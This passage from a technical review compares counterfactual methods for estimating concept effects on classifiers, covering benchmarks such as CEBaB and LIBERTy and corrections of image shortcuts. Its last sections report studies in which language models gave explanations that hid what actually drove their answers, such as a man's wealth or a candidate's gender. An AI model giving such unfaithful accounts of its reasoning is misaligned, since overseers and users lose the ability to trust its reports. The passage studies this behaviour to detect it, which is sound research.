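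- rewrites by ChatGPT in which the waiter is friendly
- other reviews with the right labels, such as one that praises a restaurant's atmosphere, pizza and service
- rewrites that change the wrong thing, such as one that drops the decor and keeps the rude waiter
- other reviews with the wrong labels

For each pair of groups, the training pulls the lobster review towards the better one (+) and away from the worse one (−) by minimising

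$$-\log\frac{\sum_{+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{-} e^{s(x,\,x_-)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between two representations, and τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when texts from the better group are much more similar to the review than texts from the worse group are.

They also tested whether it helps to average the estimates from ten matches or ten rewrites. These are the scores for BERT:

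| Method | L2, one text | Cosine, one text | Norm difference, one text | L2, ten texts | Cosine, ten texts | Norm difference, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any review with the aspect's new value | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Matching on labels | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Learned matching | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
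| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| T5 trained on human rewrites | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The set-up differs from the 2022 one. The classifiers were trained only on original reviews, the pool of candidate matches was half of the exclusive training set, and all 24 changes had equal weight. Still, matching on labels gets almost the same scores for BERT in both papers, so a rough comparison is reasonable.

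Rewriting recovered the measured effects best by a wide margin, and the methods ranked similarly for the four other classifiers, including two versions of the language model Llama 2. Learned matching did better than matching on labels, but averaging over several matches removed much of the difference. On L2 and cosine distance, averaging ten reviews that share only the new value of one aspect gave better estimates than using a single review with all four labels right. Averaging removes some of the noise from individual reviews and also shrinks the estimates, which tends to lower the L2 distance. For one classifier, the error of learned matching was lowest with about 20 matches and rose after that, as the matches became less similar to the original.

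When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the pool, the L2 of learned matching for BERT fell to 0.14, far below that of any language model. This shows that the method can pick out a good counterfactual when one is available. But the error is exactly zero whenever the method chooses the text that defines the reference effect, so the result doesn't show how well it would explain a model when no such text exists.

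They left out the older methods such as S-Learner, saying that matching had beaten all of them in 2022, but S-Learner had a lower L2 that year (0.74 against 0.81 for matching). Learned matching, at 0.70, may still be better than S-Learner, but we can't tell because the two scores come from different set-ups.

To check their conclusions on other data, Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. The task is to decide whether a tweet supports or opposes something, and the concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals, for example by making a tweet sound as if a farmer had written it. ChatGPT's rewrites again came closest, with an L2 of 0.22 for one classifier and 0.36 for another, compared with 0.46 and 0.71 for learned matching. This only weakly confirms the earlier result, because two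 language models from the same company may well rewrite tweets in similar ways, and Gat and colleagues caution that a model produced the reference texts. The three concepts also had little effect on the first classifier's predictions, which keeps L2 low for any method that estimates small effects. ChatGPT's cosine distance for that classifier was 0.74, so it often got the direction of the effect wrong.

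GPT-3 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT were much weaker than current language models, so these scores are not a good guide to how closely a current model's rewrites would match human ones.

### Scores when some labels are missing

Matching and S-Learner need labels for every aspect, which real datasets rarely have. Gao and Chen hid one or two of CEBaB's four aspects from each method and compared their Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE), the regression with pseudo-concepts described earlier, with three others. For BERT, the averages over all choices of hidden aspects were:

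| Method | L2, one hidden | Cosine, one hidden | L2, two hidden | Cosine, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1.52 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Causal Proxy Model with marker | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| MCCE | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.56 |

These L2 scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Matching's L2 error is the distance between two classifier outputs. Its average is 1.52, but two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart. Gao and Chen may have used logits, which have no such limit, so their scores can only be used to rank the methods within their table.

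Gao and Chen's S-Learner also differs from the original. Abraham and colleagues subtract one of the regression's predictions from another, which cancels any error the regression makes on both versions of a review. Gao and Chen subtract the classifier's actual output instead, as they do for MCCE. The regression's error therefore remains in the estimate, and MCCE benefits because it fits each review more closely.

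One row of the results for Llama 3, a newer language model, looks like a copying error. With one aspect hidden, the cosine distances for matching, S-Learner and the Causal Proxy Model are identical to those for RoBERTa, including the standard deviations. Matching also scores worse in that row (0.72) than with two aspects hidden (0.64), although its scores for one and two hidden aspects are the same everywhere else in the table. MCCE's apparent lead on cosine distance is therefore doubtful.

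MCCE and the Causal Proxy Model nearly tie for BERT, except that MCCE is ahead on cosine distance with two hidden aspects. This comparison is useful because the Causal Proxy Model learned from human rewrites, while MCCE used only ordinary labelled reviews. If the tie holds on other datasets, investigators could get estimates of similar quality without paying anyone to rewrite texts, but Gao and Chen tested MCCE only on CEBaB.

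## Do the results hold when the counterfactuals come from a known causal model?

The reference effects in CEBaB depend on how people chose to reword each review. LIBERTy, a set of benchmarks by Toker and colleagues, instead uses equations to determine the value of every concept and a language model, GPT-4o, to turn the values into a text. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one value, rerun the equations and have GPT-4o write the text again. Estimating effects from a language model's rewrites worked best on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it did worse on average than every kind of matching.

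### One nurse, two interviews

GPT-4o receives a list of concept values, a persona and a template, but not the equations. In the dataset about violence against nurses, the persona is three facts about a nurse's life and the template is a series of interview questions. GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next word, so the same input should give the same text. If it sampled words at random, a text and its counterfactual might tell different stories for reasons unrelated to the concept. Without the personas and templates, each combination of concept values would produce only one text, and the texts would be repetitive.

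The result is a structural counterfactual, which comes from changing one variable in a fully specified causal model while keeping its random inputs fixed. Pearl's procedure has three steps. First, abduction recovers the random inputs that produced the original. These usually have to be inferred from the data, but here the investigators recorded them. Then action sets the concept to its new value. Finally, prediction reruns the equations with the same random inputs.

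One of the published examples is an interview with James, an African American nurse who works in psychiatry. The investigators change his gender. A nurse's department comes from this equation, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 3:

$$\text{department} = \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

*G* is 1 for men and 0 for women, and *R* codes race, with 0 for African American nurses. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. The example doesn't give a value for the random input ε<sub>D</sub>, but 0.8 reproduces both departments. The table also sets the random input for violence to its average of 0.3.

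| | Original | After do(gender = female) |
|---|---|---|
| Random input for department | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Department before rounding | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Department | Psychiatry | Intensive care |
| Severity of violence before rounding | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Severity of violence | Physical | Verbal |

Half of the fall in severity comes directly from gender, and the other half from the change of department. Licence and seniority also depend on gender, but here the shift was too small to move either to another level. GPT-4o then writes an interview with a female nurse in intensive care, using the same persona and questions. Only replacing "male" with "female" in the original interview would have left the nurse in psychiatry.

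The two interviews also differ in ways that the equations don't require. James has a name and the second nurse doesn't. He says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while she says she trained as a practical nurse from the start. In a job application example, changing a candidate's socioeconomic background from low to medium produces a statement that also mentions leading teams and "a proven track record". In a medical example, removing slight weakness from a patient's symptoms produces a new post that complains about struggling to keep up with a niece and nephew.

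Fixing the decoding makes these differences repeatable, but they can still be large. The measured effect includes GPT-4o's writing patterns, such as how often it mentions leadership for each socioeconomic background, so a classifier that gives higher scores for leadership will appear to respond to socioeconomic background.

Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. They gave the pairs an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts in two parallel worlds. They found 94.2% of the concept values stated or implied in the texts, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If a text doesn't express a concept's value, intervening on that value can't show how a classifier responds to the concept.

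### Three datasets

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Causal structure | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | Seven concepts influence the outcome, and some influence each other | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes seven symptoms | 932 |
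| CV screening | Personal statement for a job application | One of three grades | Gender, race and age affect the grade only through education and other concepts | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. The violence graph follows a published study of nurses in Minnesota, and the other two draw on medical sources and American labour statistics. The templates for the forum posts and job applications come from real posts and statements.

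The explanations cover five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 are fairly small language models that the investigators trained on each dataset. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o received only written instructions.

### Scoring the order of effects

The error in LIBERTy is the mean of the three distances used with CEBaB (L2, cosine and norm difference). The benchmark adds a second measure based on the order-faithfulness criterion of Gat and colleagues. Their criterion is a yes-or-no condition on average effects. Toker and colleagues turn it into a score for individual texts. For one text and two concept changes, with reference effects *r*₁ and *r*₂ and estimates *e*₁ and *e*₂, it is

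$$\mathrm{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r_{1k} - r_{2k}) = \mathrm{sign}(e_{1k} - e_{2k})\big]$$

*K* is the number of classes, and the bracket counts as 1 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. The final score is an average over texts and pairs of changes. Suppose we compare a change of gender with a change of age:

| Change in probability | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
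|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect of gender | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Reference effect of age | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gender minus age | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Estimated effect of gender | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Estimated effect of age | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Gender minus age | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Random guessing would average about 0.5. Always predicting no effect does quite well on L2 distance, but it scores 0 here whenever the reference effects differ, provided that zero counts as its own sign. A difference of 0.001 between two effects counts as much as a difference of 0.5, so accidental changes in wording can lower the score.

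### Matching overtakes rewriting

The matching methods find texts that already have the new concept value and average the results for the three closest ones. They differ in how they measure closeness. The best method trains a DeBERTa encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into numbers, to predict the outcome, and then compares texts using the encoder's representations. The investigators used Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model from 2024, to rewrite texts. LEACE, the erasure method mentioned earlier, applies only to the disease data.

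| Method | Average error | Average order-faithfulness | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
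| Matching, encoder not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | n/a | 0.65 | n/a |

The winning method does best when the explained model is also a DeBERTa classifier trained on the same task, with an average error of 0.16. Its error for GPT-4o is 0.48. For GPT-4o on the job applications, rewriting has the lowest error of all the methods (0.43, compared with 0.50 for the winning method), though its order-faithfulness is slightly lower.

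The size of the lead for trained classifiers is hard to explain. An encoder trained to predict violence should place interviews with similar predictions close together, so the closest interviews with female nurses should be ones the classifier already scores much like James's. Subtracting the scores should then give an effect that is too small, yet the error for DeBERTa on the violence data is only 0.11. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produces more meaningful neighbours, but this doesn't address the problem. Their code is public, so someone could check which texts the method selects.

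The researchers also ranked whole concepts by their average importance. The encoder trained on the task ordered between 78% and 88% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, and rewriting ordered between 48% and 77% correctly. ConceptSHAP, the attribution method that also did badly on CEBaB, ordered fewer than half correctly on each of the three datasets.

### Why did rewriting fall behind?

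Toker and colleagues attribute rewriting's success on CEBaB to its resemblance to human editing. They argue that it fails on LIBERTy because its edits follow rules of thumb rather than the mechanism that generated the data. Matched texts do come from that mechanism.

A competing explanation is that the reference effects in LIBERTy are total effects, while a light edit of one concept estimates something closer to a direct effect. Gat and colleagues had already pointed out that which effect a rewrite estimates depends on whether its instructions hold the intermediate concepts fixed. Gemini had no way to infer that a female nurse would have worked in intensive care, so on this view its rewrite was reasonable but estimated a different effect from the reference.

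The results on the disease data are evidence against this being the main reason. The two kinds of effect are nearly equal there, because only two of the seven symptoms influence another one (light sensitivity and nasal congestion can each worsen a headache). Rewriting should therefore do best on the disease data, but it does worst, with an order-faithfulness of 0.36. The two methods that match on predicted concepts are further evidence against this explanation. They look for texts in which every other concept stays the same, so they are also meant to estimate direct effects, yet they come second and third.

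The distinction may matter a little for the job applications. The investigators tried four instructions for rewriting them and tested each on the three trained classifiers:

| Instruction to Gemini | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change one concept and keep everything else | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Change one concept, keep its causes fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Same, and adjust the listed intermediate concepts if necessary | 0.57 | 0.54 |
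| Change one concept and adjust any linked concepts if necessary | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The instruction that asks for a direct effect does worst, though the gap is small. Toker and colleagues write that the third instruction works best and use it in all their other experiments, but the fourth does better in their own results. They call the fourth instruction "Fix All", although it allows linked concepts to change.

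The disease data are also a problem for their explanation, since there are few causal links between the symptoms for Gemini to get wrong. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch. Suppose an odd phrase in a patient's post makes a model give influenza a probability of 0.9, when posts with the same symptoms usually get 0.6. GPT-4o's new post lacks the phrase and gets 0.6, as do the matched posts on average. Gemini's light edit keeps the phrase, and the probability stays at 0.9. Matching then correctly predicts the fall of 0.3, while rewriting predicts no change, even if changing the symptom has no effect.

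A sham edit could test this. GPT-4o would write each post again from the same symptoms, with a trivial change in the instructions, to measure how far the predictions move. Changing one concept in the list while keeping the others at their original values could also separate direct from total effects. Both experiments require only more calls to GPT-4o and the explained models.

Matching also averages over three texts, while the description of rewriting mentions only one edit per text. Averaging over several texts improved both methods on CEBaB, and it improved matching more. Newer language models might write better counterfactuals than Gemini-1.5-Pro, but they still couldn't infer equations they haven't been shown.

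### Do language models ignore race, gender and age?

The counterfactual pairs also measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. The sensitivity score is the average of the summed absolute changes described earlier, and it can't exceed 2. The last column of the table gives the concept's effect on the true outcome, according to the equations.

| Dataset and concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
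|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| CVs: race | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CVs: gender | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| CVs: age | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

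In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Toker and colleagues report that proprietary models show "markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts", probably because developers trained them to be less biased. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model of the five. It has the lowest scores for gender and age on the job applications, but on the violence data it has the highest score for race, about 50% above the true effect.

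That high score doesn't show that GPT-4o treats race itself as a risk factor. GPT-4o may be reacting to nurses who now work in emergency care. In the equations, moving from the lowest race code to the highest raises the department's value by 1.2 before rounding, and GPT-4o responds more strongly to the department than to anything else in the interviews (1.203). Its instructions also list race among the factors "known to be linked" to workplace violence. Measuring its response to race alone would require pairs in which the department stays the same.

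It is also unclear whether training meant to reduce bias caused the low scores. GPT-4o's scores for a nurse's licence (0.279) and years of experience (0.256) are lower than its scores for any demographic concept in the interviews. On the job applications, it responds about as weakly to certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251) as to gender. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to ignore certificates. GPT-4o also was not trained on the data from which the smaller models learned the invented relationships, so there is no reason to expect its scores to match the true effects. Comparing a model before and after the training meant to reduce bias would be a much better test.

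A more basic problem is that Llama may be reacting to the rewording that comes with every counterfactual. The effects of rewording can't cancel out because the scores use absolute values. Llama's scores on the violence data lie between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, although the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. A model that responded to the concepts would probably respond to some more than others. Llama's sensitivity to race could therefore be close to zero, and the other models' scores may include a similar amount of noise.

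Toker and colleagues conclude that Qwen reflects the causal structure most accurately of the trained classifiers, which holds for the violence data but not for the job applications. On the violence data, Qwen's scores differ from the true effects by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. On the job applications, DeBERTa is closer (0.18, compared with 0.22), and Qwen grades only 49% of the candidates correctly.

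### Synthetic text and an assumed graph

The researchers instructed GPT-4o to mention every concept explicitly. One fictional applicant introduces herself as "a 41-year-old Black/African American woman", which real applicants rarely do. A hiring model may respond differently to a name or a university that only hints at race, so the measured sensitivities are a poor guide to how it would treat real applications.

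Toker and colleagues reply that language models now write a growing share of real text. They also argue that the causal graph needn't be true, because an explanation only has to match the model it explains. This is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of explanation methods, because a classifier's response to two given texts is real, whatever produced them. But the graph determines which pairs of texts count as a change of race. If race had no influence on a nurse's department in the graph, GPT-4o's score of 0.724 might be much lower. A different graph could also change the ranking of methods, and three graphs by the same researchers are a small sample.

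GPT-4o wrote the texts and is also one of the explained models. It may recover the concept values from its own phrasing more easily than other models can, which would distort comparisons of sensitivity between models. A second version of each dataset, written by another model from the same values, would help.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to LIBERTy by some of the same researchers. They try to learn the graph among the concepts from the explained model instead of assuming one. The arrows run from the text to the concepts as the model perceives them, and then to the prediction, whereas in LIBERTy they run from the concepts to the text and then to the prediction.

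The model being explained proposes the concepts, labels each text and writes chains of counterfactuals, changing one concept at a time. It keeps a rewrite only if its own labels show that the intended concept changed and that no more than one or two others did. An algorithm then uses the labelled texts to search for a causal graph. There is no true graph to compare the result with, and a model that mislabels a concept will make the same mistake when it checks its own rewrites, so this method can't replace the reference effects in LIBERTy.

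Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three language models on several tasks, including LIBERTy's synthetic disease posts and a collection of real film reviews. The models relied on similar concepts to one another for the disease posts, but their concepts differed for the reviews. Some agreement on the posts was likely, because GPT-4o wrote each one from a short list of symptoms. With ordinary text, researchers may first have to find out which concepts a particular model uses.

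## Can the estimates show whether a correction worked or a stated reason is true?

When a classifier turns out to rely on an artifact, its developers may retrain it or edit its internal computations. The counterfactual pairs that revealed the problem can then test the correction. For each pair, the investigator measures the artifact's effect on the original classifier *f* and on the corrected classifier *f*\*, and subtracts one from the other:

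$$d_i = \left[f(x_i^{C=1}) - f(x_i^{C=0})\right] - \left[f^*(x_i^{C=1}) - f^*(x_i^{C=0})\right]$$

The average of these differences is the reduction in the artifact's effect. Suppose the average effect of a ruler falls from 0.30 to 0.06 over 100 pairs, and the *d*<sub>i</sub> have a standard deviation of 0.10. The reduction is then 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.26. Testing the corrected classifier on different photographs would lose the precision that comes from pairing.

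### Flattened outputs

A smaller effect doesn't prove that the correction was any good. A developer could pull every score towards 0.5 by replacing *f* with 0.5 + 0.2(*f* − 0.5), which shrinks the effect of everything by 80%. In this invented example, an irregular border is a genuine sign of melanoma:

| Average change in malignancy score | Original classifier | Flattened classifier | Targeted correction |
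|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a ruler | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Making the border irregular | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

An investigator who measured only the ruler's effect would rate the two corrected classifiers equally, even though the flattened one, like the original, responds three-quarters as strongly to a ruler as to an irregular border. The flattened classifier also assigns every photograph to the same class as the original does, so a ruler changes the same number of diagnoses.

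Counting changed diagnoses would reveal this kind of flattening, but it would miss the problem with a classifier that gives every lesion a score of 0.1. Rulers never change that classifier's diagnosis, and its accuracy may be high if most lesions are harmless. Measuring the effect of the lesion's border would show that the classifier ignores the lesion as well as the ruler.

Real corrections can accidentally damage useful concepts. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe a method that deletes the part of a model's representation lying along an artifact's direction. They warn of "collateral damage" when the artifact shares that direction with a valid concept. A variant reduces this risk by deleting that part only when the model detects the artifact in the image.

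### Tennis rackets without people

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) is an early study that used interventions to find shortcuts and also tried to correct them. Its classifier detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without people. In photographs that showed both a person and a racket, covering the people with grey rectangles changed the classifier's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

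In 29 of the about 2,700 pairs of objects tested this way, hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. The average across all pairs was only 10%, so the grey rectangles alone are unlikely to explain the large effects.

The correction, SPIRE, retrains the classifier on edited photographs that break the link between people and rackets. Hiding people only in photographs with rackets would create a new shortcut, because every grey rectangle would then indicate a racket. SPIRE therefore also hides the racket in an equal number of photographs.

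Plumb and colleagues judged the result mainly on unedited photographs, because a classifier can learn to handle one kind of edit while still relying on the shortcut. Averaged over the 29 pairs, the gap in accuracy between photographs with and without the second object shrank by 14% when the target object was present and by 28% when it was absent. Average precision, which measures how well the scores pick out the target object, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced mix of photographs. The correction therefore had a real but modest effect. It worked much better for a classifier that used aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, raising average precision on the balanced mix from 48.9 to 83.2.

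They also point out that a correction could close the accuracy gaps by making the classifier worse on the photographs it had handled well. Something like this may have happened in their skin-lesion experiment, where coloured stickers were the artifact. An older method, Feature Splitting, shrank both gaps by more than SPIRE did, but it lowered average precision on the original mix of images from 78.3 to 70.7, compared with 78.8 for SPIRE. The results varied considerably between training runs, and so few malignant lesions had stickers that part of the evaluation had to use edited images.

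They also removed the target object itself, which should change the prediction. After correction by any of four older methods, including Feature Splitting, removing the target changed the prediction less often than before. Measuring only the effect of the unwanted object would miss this kind of damage.

### Corrections that accuracy misjudges

A correction can raise accuracy without removing the shortcut it targets. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The developers retrained it without the affected images, and separately switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Both corrections raised accuracy on clean test images, with accuracy for melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the developers pasted rulers and plasters into clean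 images or tinted the skin red, the classifier with neurons switched off was only slightly less sensitive to these changes. Red skin still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanomas by more than 20%. Several neurons can represent the same concept, as Pahde and colleagues note, so the remaining ones may have carried enough information to preserve the shortcut.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured a correction with generated images. Their classifiers were trained to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The artifact was the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or from the back. The researchers built training sets in which the view predicted effusion increasingly strongly. In the most extreme set, 81% of the images from one view showed effusion,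 compared with 0.6% from the other.

To correct the classifiers, they added copies of the training images with the view flipped. These are the results for the most extreme training set, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Measure | No correction | Flipped copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that change when the view is flipped | 59.3% | 11.5% |
| AUC on real images | 0.703 | 0.712 |
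| AUC on images with the view flipped | 0.531 | 0.683 |

The AUC on real images hardly changed because the test set contained the same correlation as the training set. The AUC on flipped images shows that the corrected classifier could still recognise effusion when the view no longer helped, so the correction did more than reduce the differences between scores.

However, part of the fall from 59.3% to 11.5% could come from a general shift in scores. Only about 12% of the images showed effusion, and a classifier that rarely gives a score above 0.5 will rarely change its prediction. Measuring the effect of adding or removing effusion would help settle this, but the image generator often failed at that edit. According to separate classifiers, it changed the view in 99.5% of test images but the effusion in only 56%.

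Two other corrections show the difference a second measurement makes. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports results for a skin-lesion classifier that was 26 percentage points more accurate on images with coloured patches than on clean ones. An existing correction method, A-ClArC, reduced the gap to 5 points. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Those images have no patches, so losing a patch-based shortcut doesn't obviously explain the drop.

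*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a more convincing result. A network had learned a shortcut involving a small patch, and adding the patch to 9,000 test images changed 33.5% of its predictions. After the network was updated with training examples chosen to counter the shortcut, the patch changed about 10% of predictions, and accuracy on cars, the class affected by the shortcut, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. In a comparable network trained without the shortcut, the patch changed 1.2% of predictions, which is a more realistic target than zero. Measured against that target, the update removed about 72% of the excess sensitivity to the patch.

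### What a near-zero effect leaves open

An average effect near zero may come from opposite effects that cancel out, or from a sample too small to reveal a real effect. If the estimated effect after correction is 0.01 but the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.12, the data are compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. It is better to decide beforehand how large an effect would be harmless, perhaps 0.02, and accept the correction only if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02.

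The result also applies only to the artifact as the investigator edited it. A classifier retrained on images with pasted-in rulers may ignore those rulers and still respond to real ones. Plumb and colleagues therefore left out checks that used the same kind of edit as the training, and Xing and colleagues corrected their classifiers with one image generator and tested them with another. But the two generators were versions of the same design, so they may have shared some flaws.

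Some corrections guarantee a zero effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), an editor rewrites each text once for every value *s* of the shortcut, and the corrected output is a weighted average of the model's predictions:

$$f^*(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\,f(x^{S=s})$$

If the edits are perfect, the two texts in a counterfactual pair produce the same set of rewrites. If the weights depend only on content relevant to the label, the two texts also get identical outputs. Testing this correction with its own editor would therefore reveal little. A better test would use texts edited by people, whose changes the editor might not fully reverse.

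A corrected classifier may have switched to another shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites 2023 research on a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on another. A melanoma classifier that stops using rulers might rely more on black frames, so each known artifact needs its own before-and-after comparison.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

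Interventions can also test the explanations that language models give for their own answers. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the investigators swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

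Matton and colleagues define a concept's effect as the change in the distribution of answers when the concept changes. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_y P(y \mid \text{edited question}) \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{edited question})}{P(y \mid \text{original question})}$$

For the nursing question, using natural logarithms, this is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. It would be zero if swapping the genders made no difference. If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them.

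They compare this effect with how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two across all the question's concepts. The score is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

A second language model, GPT-4o, does most of the preparation. It lists the concepts in each question, sorts them into categories and writes the counterfactuals by replacing a concept's value or removing the information. It also judges which concepts each explanation cites.

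Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version of a question. That is a small sample for measuring one effect, since a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. They therefore estimated all the effects together with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as gender and wealth, have effects of similar size, although their directions may differ. The model moves noisy estimates towards what is typical of the category, which makes them more stable but can understate the effect of a concept that matters far more than others in its category. Another hierarchical model combines the faithfulness scores of different questions in the same way.

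### Hidden bias and hidden caution

The first test used 30 questions about pairs of people, written to elicit answers based on stereotypes. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. "Effect" is the divergence, and "cited" is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason.

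| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 cited | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the men's wealth and hardly at all on what the men were doing, but its explanations always cited what they were doing and never their wealth. Its faithfulness score was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, so a high score doesn't rule out a serious omission.

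Claude's score of 0.45 is hard to interpret because its three effects are equal to two decimal places, and a correlation requires variation. The score must come from tiny differences between the effects and from information borrowed from other questions. The score's 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

The individual edits are more informative than the scores. All three models almost always answered the original question with "undetermined", and the reason given in the GPT models' explanations was that the situation was ambiguous. After GPT-4o removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training had made the models cautious about questions that mention social identity, and that their explanations hid this. Swapping the men's wealth showed that both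 GPT models chose the man asking for help more often when he was rich, a bias that is the opposite of the usual stereotype.

Across all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 had the highest faithfulness score, at 0.75, followed by Claude at 0.62 and GPT-4o at 0.56. The 90% intervals overlap widely, so this ranking is uncertain. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one of these questions, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of Claude's explanations cited it.

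All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because a model may infer a missing detail from the others.

### Deleting the evidence

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler test on 150 questions from the same medical exam collection. Six models each answered the questions and cited about five clinical concepts per answer. The researchers deleted the text that mentioned one cited concept, asked the question again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this test.

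This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers change anyway. The study contains two useful comparisons, although it doesn't use them for this purpose. The investigators asked each unedited question ten times, and they also tested paraphrases, which work as sham edits because they were meant to keep every clinical detail.

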